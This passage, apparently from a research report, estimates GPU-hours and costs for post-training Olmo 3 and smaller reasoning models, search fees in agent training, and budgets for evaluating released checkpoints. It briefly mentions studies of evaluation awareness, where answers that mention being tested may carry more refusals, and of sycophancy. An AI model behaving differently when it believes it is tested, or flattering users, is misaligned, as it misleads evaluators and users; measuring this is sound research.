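| Olmo 3 32B Think, one SFT run | 256 GPUs for 36 hours | 9,216 | $18,400 | $31,200 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, one DPO run | 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours | At most 1,152 | $2,300 | $3,900 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, one RL run | 28 nodes for 5 days | 26,880 | $53,800 | $91,100 |
| Extension to Olmo 3.1 | 224 GPUs for 21 days | 112,896 | $226,000 | $383,000 |
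| All Olmo 3 32B Think post-training | 1,024 GPUs for about 9 days | 221,184 | $442,000 | $750,000 |

**The smallest runs.** Wang and colleagues report a headline cost of $9 for Tina, less than a third of the figure in the table. That covers $8 for training to step 450 and $1 for evaluating that one checkpoint. But someone repeating the experiment wouldn't know in advance to stop at step 450. Finishing the run costs $14, and evaluating all 17 checkpoints costs another $17.

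The extra evaluations show that the run improved the model, but that the $9 checkpoint, from step 450, makes the improvement look about twice as large as it typically was. The starting model averaged 41.2 over six benchmarks. The trained model averaged 50.6 at step 450, 43.1 at step 500, and 46.0 across the 17 checkpoints. The paper's experiments cost $526 in total, including $130 for evaluation.

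**Mid-sized runs.** The SimpleRL-Zoo hardware and hours come from *simpleRL reason*. Sampling fewer answers per problem takes less compute, but training a 24B model became unstable when Zeng and colleagues cut the number from eight to four or one. Raising it from eight to 32 improved accuracy by about 6 points after 100 steps, but required generating four times as many answers.

The Open-Reasoner-Zero estimate is much less certain than the others because it combines figures from two projects. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B run used 16 nodes and sampled 8,192 answers per step, the same number of answers as SimpleRL-Zoo. It trained for 1,200 steps in total, compared with SimpleRL-Zoo's 100, so the estimate is 12 times SimpleRL-Zoo's 2,304 GPU-hours. This leaves out differences in answer length and the compute needed to train a critic, which could easily raise the total.

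**SFT on a 7B or 8B model.** OpenEuroLLM's repeat of the Think SFT stage used 45 billion tokens. Training a 7B model on that many tokens would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, or $8,000 at $3.39 per GPU-hour. At Ai2's 7B pretraining speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, it would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, but SFT is probably slower than pretraining. Ai2's 32B SFT runs took 9,216 GPU-hours each, while 45 billion tokens would take 6,400 at the 32B model's pretraining speed. The 2,300 figure assumes that those runs also used about 45 billion tokens and that the same ratio applies to the 7B model.

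The same rule gives a rough estimate for the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B because the model is close enough in size. At $3.39 an hour, each billion tokens would cost about $120 to $180. The total should be far lower than for the Think models because its training data consists of answers without long written reasoning.

Post-training Olmo 3 32B once, with one SFT run, one DPO run and one five-day RL run, takes about 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ai2 reserved about six times as much cluster time for this phase, which would cost $442,000 at the same rate.

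An outsider who already has Ai2's settings can avoid much of that difference. The three extra SFT runs in Ai2's learning-rate sweep cost about $55,000. Ai2 then spent another 12 hours evaluating and merging checkpoints, and DPO took several days because the cluster was unstable. Some of the 1,024 GPUs may also have been idle or working on other Olmo 3 models at times.

Post-training is still a small part of the total cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full 56 days, including pretraining, at $2.75 million. That total excludes the later extension to Olmo 3.1, which used three times as many GPU-hours as the single path through post-training.

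### What the headline figures leave out

Most of these figures leave out the cost of producing the model or data that the run started from. Tina starts from DeepSeek's distilled model, and TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zoo start from base models that other companies pretrained. Nobody repeating these runs has to pay for that earlier work, but the $9 figure doesn't cover building a reasoning model from scratch.

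Generating answers with a larger model can take an especially large amount of compute. Ai2 benchmarked its RL code's text generation at 2,949 tokens per second on a node of eight A100s. Generating a billion tokens at that speed takes about 750 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times as many as training a 7B model on them. The comparison is crude, because the two figures come from different chips and the benchmark generated only 128 answers at a time. It still shows why SFT on somebody else's reasoning traces can take little compute even if producing the traces took a lot.

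Generating answers also takes most of the compute in RL. In a representative Olmo 3 run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and the trainer was busy for only 125 of them. The 32B run used 20 nodes to generate answers and 8 to update the weights. The missing rollouts therefore took more compute to produce than anything else in the run.

Checking the model's answers also costs money. Ai2 runs the model's code against tests on Amazon's cloud service and hosts a 32B judge model for chat prompts. Multiplying the number of training GPUs by the hours they run leaves out both costs.

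Making a run cheaper can also make it harder to repeat. In Ai2's benchmark, updating the weights while answers were still being generated raised the speed from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second, but it also means a single rollout can come from more than one version of the model. Turning this feature off avoids that, at about twice the cost of generation.

### Reading checkpoints that already exist

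Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the evaluation-awareness study on ten RL checkpoints of the 32B model. With 444 prompts and eight rollouts each, that is

$$444 \times 8 \times 10 = 35{,}520 \text{ rollouts}.$$

The cost depends mostly on how long the answers are. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens during RL, but those were responses to hard training problems. For harmful requests, 5,000 tokens per answer is a plausible assumption, which gives about 178 million tokens in total.

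The best available figure for generation speed is again the 2,949 tokens per second from Ai2's benchmark. That run used only about 1% of the node's capacity for arithmetic, which suggests a model of about 7B parameters or fewer. A 32B model generating at that speed would have used over 7%. The benchmark spent much more time reading the weights from memory than doing arithmetic, so a reasonable guess is that a 32B model is slower in proportion to its size, by a factor of about 4.6 (32/7).

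| Model and answer length | GPU-hours for ten checkpoints | At $2 | At $3.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 tokens | 134 | $270 | $450 |
| 7B, 14,628 tokens | 392 | $780 | $1,330 |
| 32B, 5,000 tokens | 612 | $1,220 | $2,070 |
| 32B, 14,628 tokens | 1,790 | $3,580 | $6,070 |

These estimates are probably too high because they combine H100 prices with the speed of an older chip. A sweep can also generate many more than 128 answers at once, which spreads each pass through the weights over more answers.

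A judge model then has to read every rollout. Judging the shorter answers costs about $60, assuming 200 output tokens per verdict and prices of $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. With a judge ten times as expensive, it would cost about $600, which is more than generating the answers with a 7B model.

**Storage.** A 32B checkpoint takes up about 64 GB at two bytes per weight, so ten take up about 640 GB. Storing all ten costs about $64 a month at an assumed $0.10 per GB per month. The researcher can instead download one checkpoint at a time and delete it after testing. Each download takes about nine minutes at one gigabit per second.

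Checkpoints for resuming training are much larger than those that hold only weights. Adam's two running averages add 256 GB for a 32B model if the developer stores them at four bytes per number. Rollouts are small by comparison. At about four bytes of text per token, 64 GB would hold around 1.1 million uncompressed rollouts of Olmo 3's average length. Storage is therefore a weak reason to withhold rollouts when publishing checkpoints.

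#### Compared with training the same run

The RL run from the DPO checkpoint to Olmo 3.1 took about 140,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $474,000 at $3.39 per GPU-hour. Testing ten of its checkpoints takes between 1/230 and 1/80 as much compute, depending on the length of the answers. The run lasted about 2,300 steps, so every 50 steps cost roughly $10,000, while testing one more checkpoint with the shorter answers costs about $210. A developer who is already paying for the run can make it more useful at very little extra cost by saving more checkpoints.

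The cost of reading is also low enough to fix some weak measurements. In the June study, too few answers to the Fortress questions mentioned a test to measure well whether those answers contained more refusals. Sampling 80 answers instead of eight to each of the 100 questions, at all ten checkpoints, would take 80,000 rollouts and cost about $4,700 for the 32B model at $3.39. If 5% of the answers mentioned a test, each checkpoint would have 400 such answers instead of 40, and the standard error of their refusal rate would fall from about 8 percentage points to 2.5. This treats the answers as independent, so the real error would be somewhat larger.

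Some measurements require the model to generate almost no text. Huang and Cai's sycophancy test measures the probability of a one-word verdict, so the model doesn't have to write thousands of tokens first. The test uses 1,440 prompts per checkpoint, which combine 240 stories, two planted verdicts and three kinds of reply. If each prompt has 300 tokens, one GPU could run a 7B model on all of them in under a minute, even at Ai2's training speed, which is less time than it would take to download the checkpoint. This helps explain how two researchers could test 741 checkpoints, while studies of written reasoning usually cover a few dozen at most.

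### Search fees in agent training

Training an agent can also involve paying for the services it uses. A deep research agent may make more than 100 searches in one attempt at a question, and a training run includes thousands of attempts. Ai2 reports search fees of $4,548 for training on the live web and $17.52 for training in the simulated environment it built for DR Tulu 2, a 260-fold difference. The original DR Tulu cost around $5,000 in search fees per run.

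The live search fees alone would pay for about 1,300 H100-hours at $3.39 each, more than a DPO run on Olmo 3 32B uses. The fees recur with every repeat, so training with five seeds would cost about $22,700 in live searches, compared with $88 in simulation.

Live search is also slow. Each attempt spent an average of 186 seconds waiting for results on the live web and 0.8 seconds in simulation. Other attempts can use the GPUs in the meantime, but search companies limit how many requests a customer can send, and Ai2 says these services can become the bottleneck. The reported cost of simulation covers only search fees, so it excludes the work of collecting the pages and generating the questions. Outsiders can avoid repeating that work by using Ai2's published environments.

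### What a budget allows

The last table uses $3.39 per GPU-hour, except for Tina and TinyZero, where it uses the developers' figures. The estimates for reading a trajectory assume 3,552 answers of 5,000 tokens each per checkpoint and include the cost of the judge. Scaling the 32B DPO run down by model size gives about 250 GPU-hours, or $850, for a 7B run. None of the budgets includes salaries or failed attempts, and not even the largest would cover repeating the whole RL run behind Olmo 3.1.

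| Budget | Reading released checkpoints | Training or re-running |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | A before-and-after comparison of two 7B checkpoints | One TinyZero run, or up to three Tina runs with different seeds |
| $1,000 | A trajectory of about 20 checkpoints at 7B, or four stage checkpoints at 32B | One 7B DPO run on edited preference data, or one 7B zero RL run like SimpleRL-Zoo's |
| $10,000 | A trajectory of about 45 checkpoints at 32B, or fewer checkpoints with many more answers each | A repeat of the 7B Think SFT stage with extra checkpoints, about ten 7B DPO runs with different seeds, or two DPO runs at 32B |
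| $100,000 | Hundreds of 32B checkpoints, across several behaviours | Four RL runs of Olmo 3 7B Think with different seeds, three 32B SFT runs, or one repeat of the first five days of RL at 32B |
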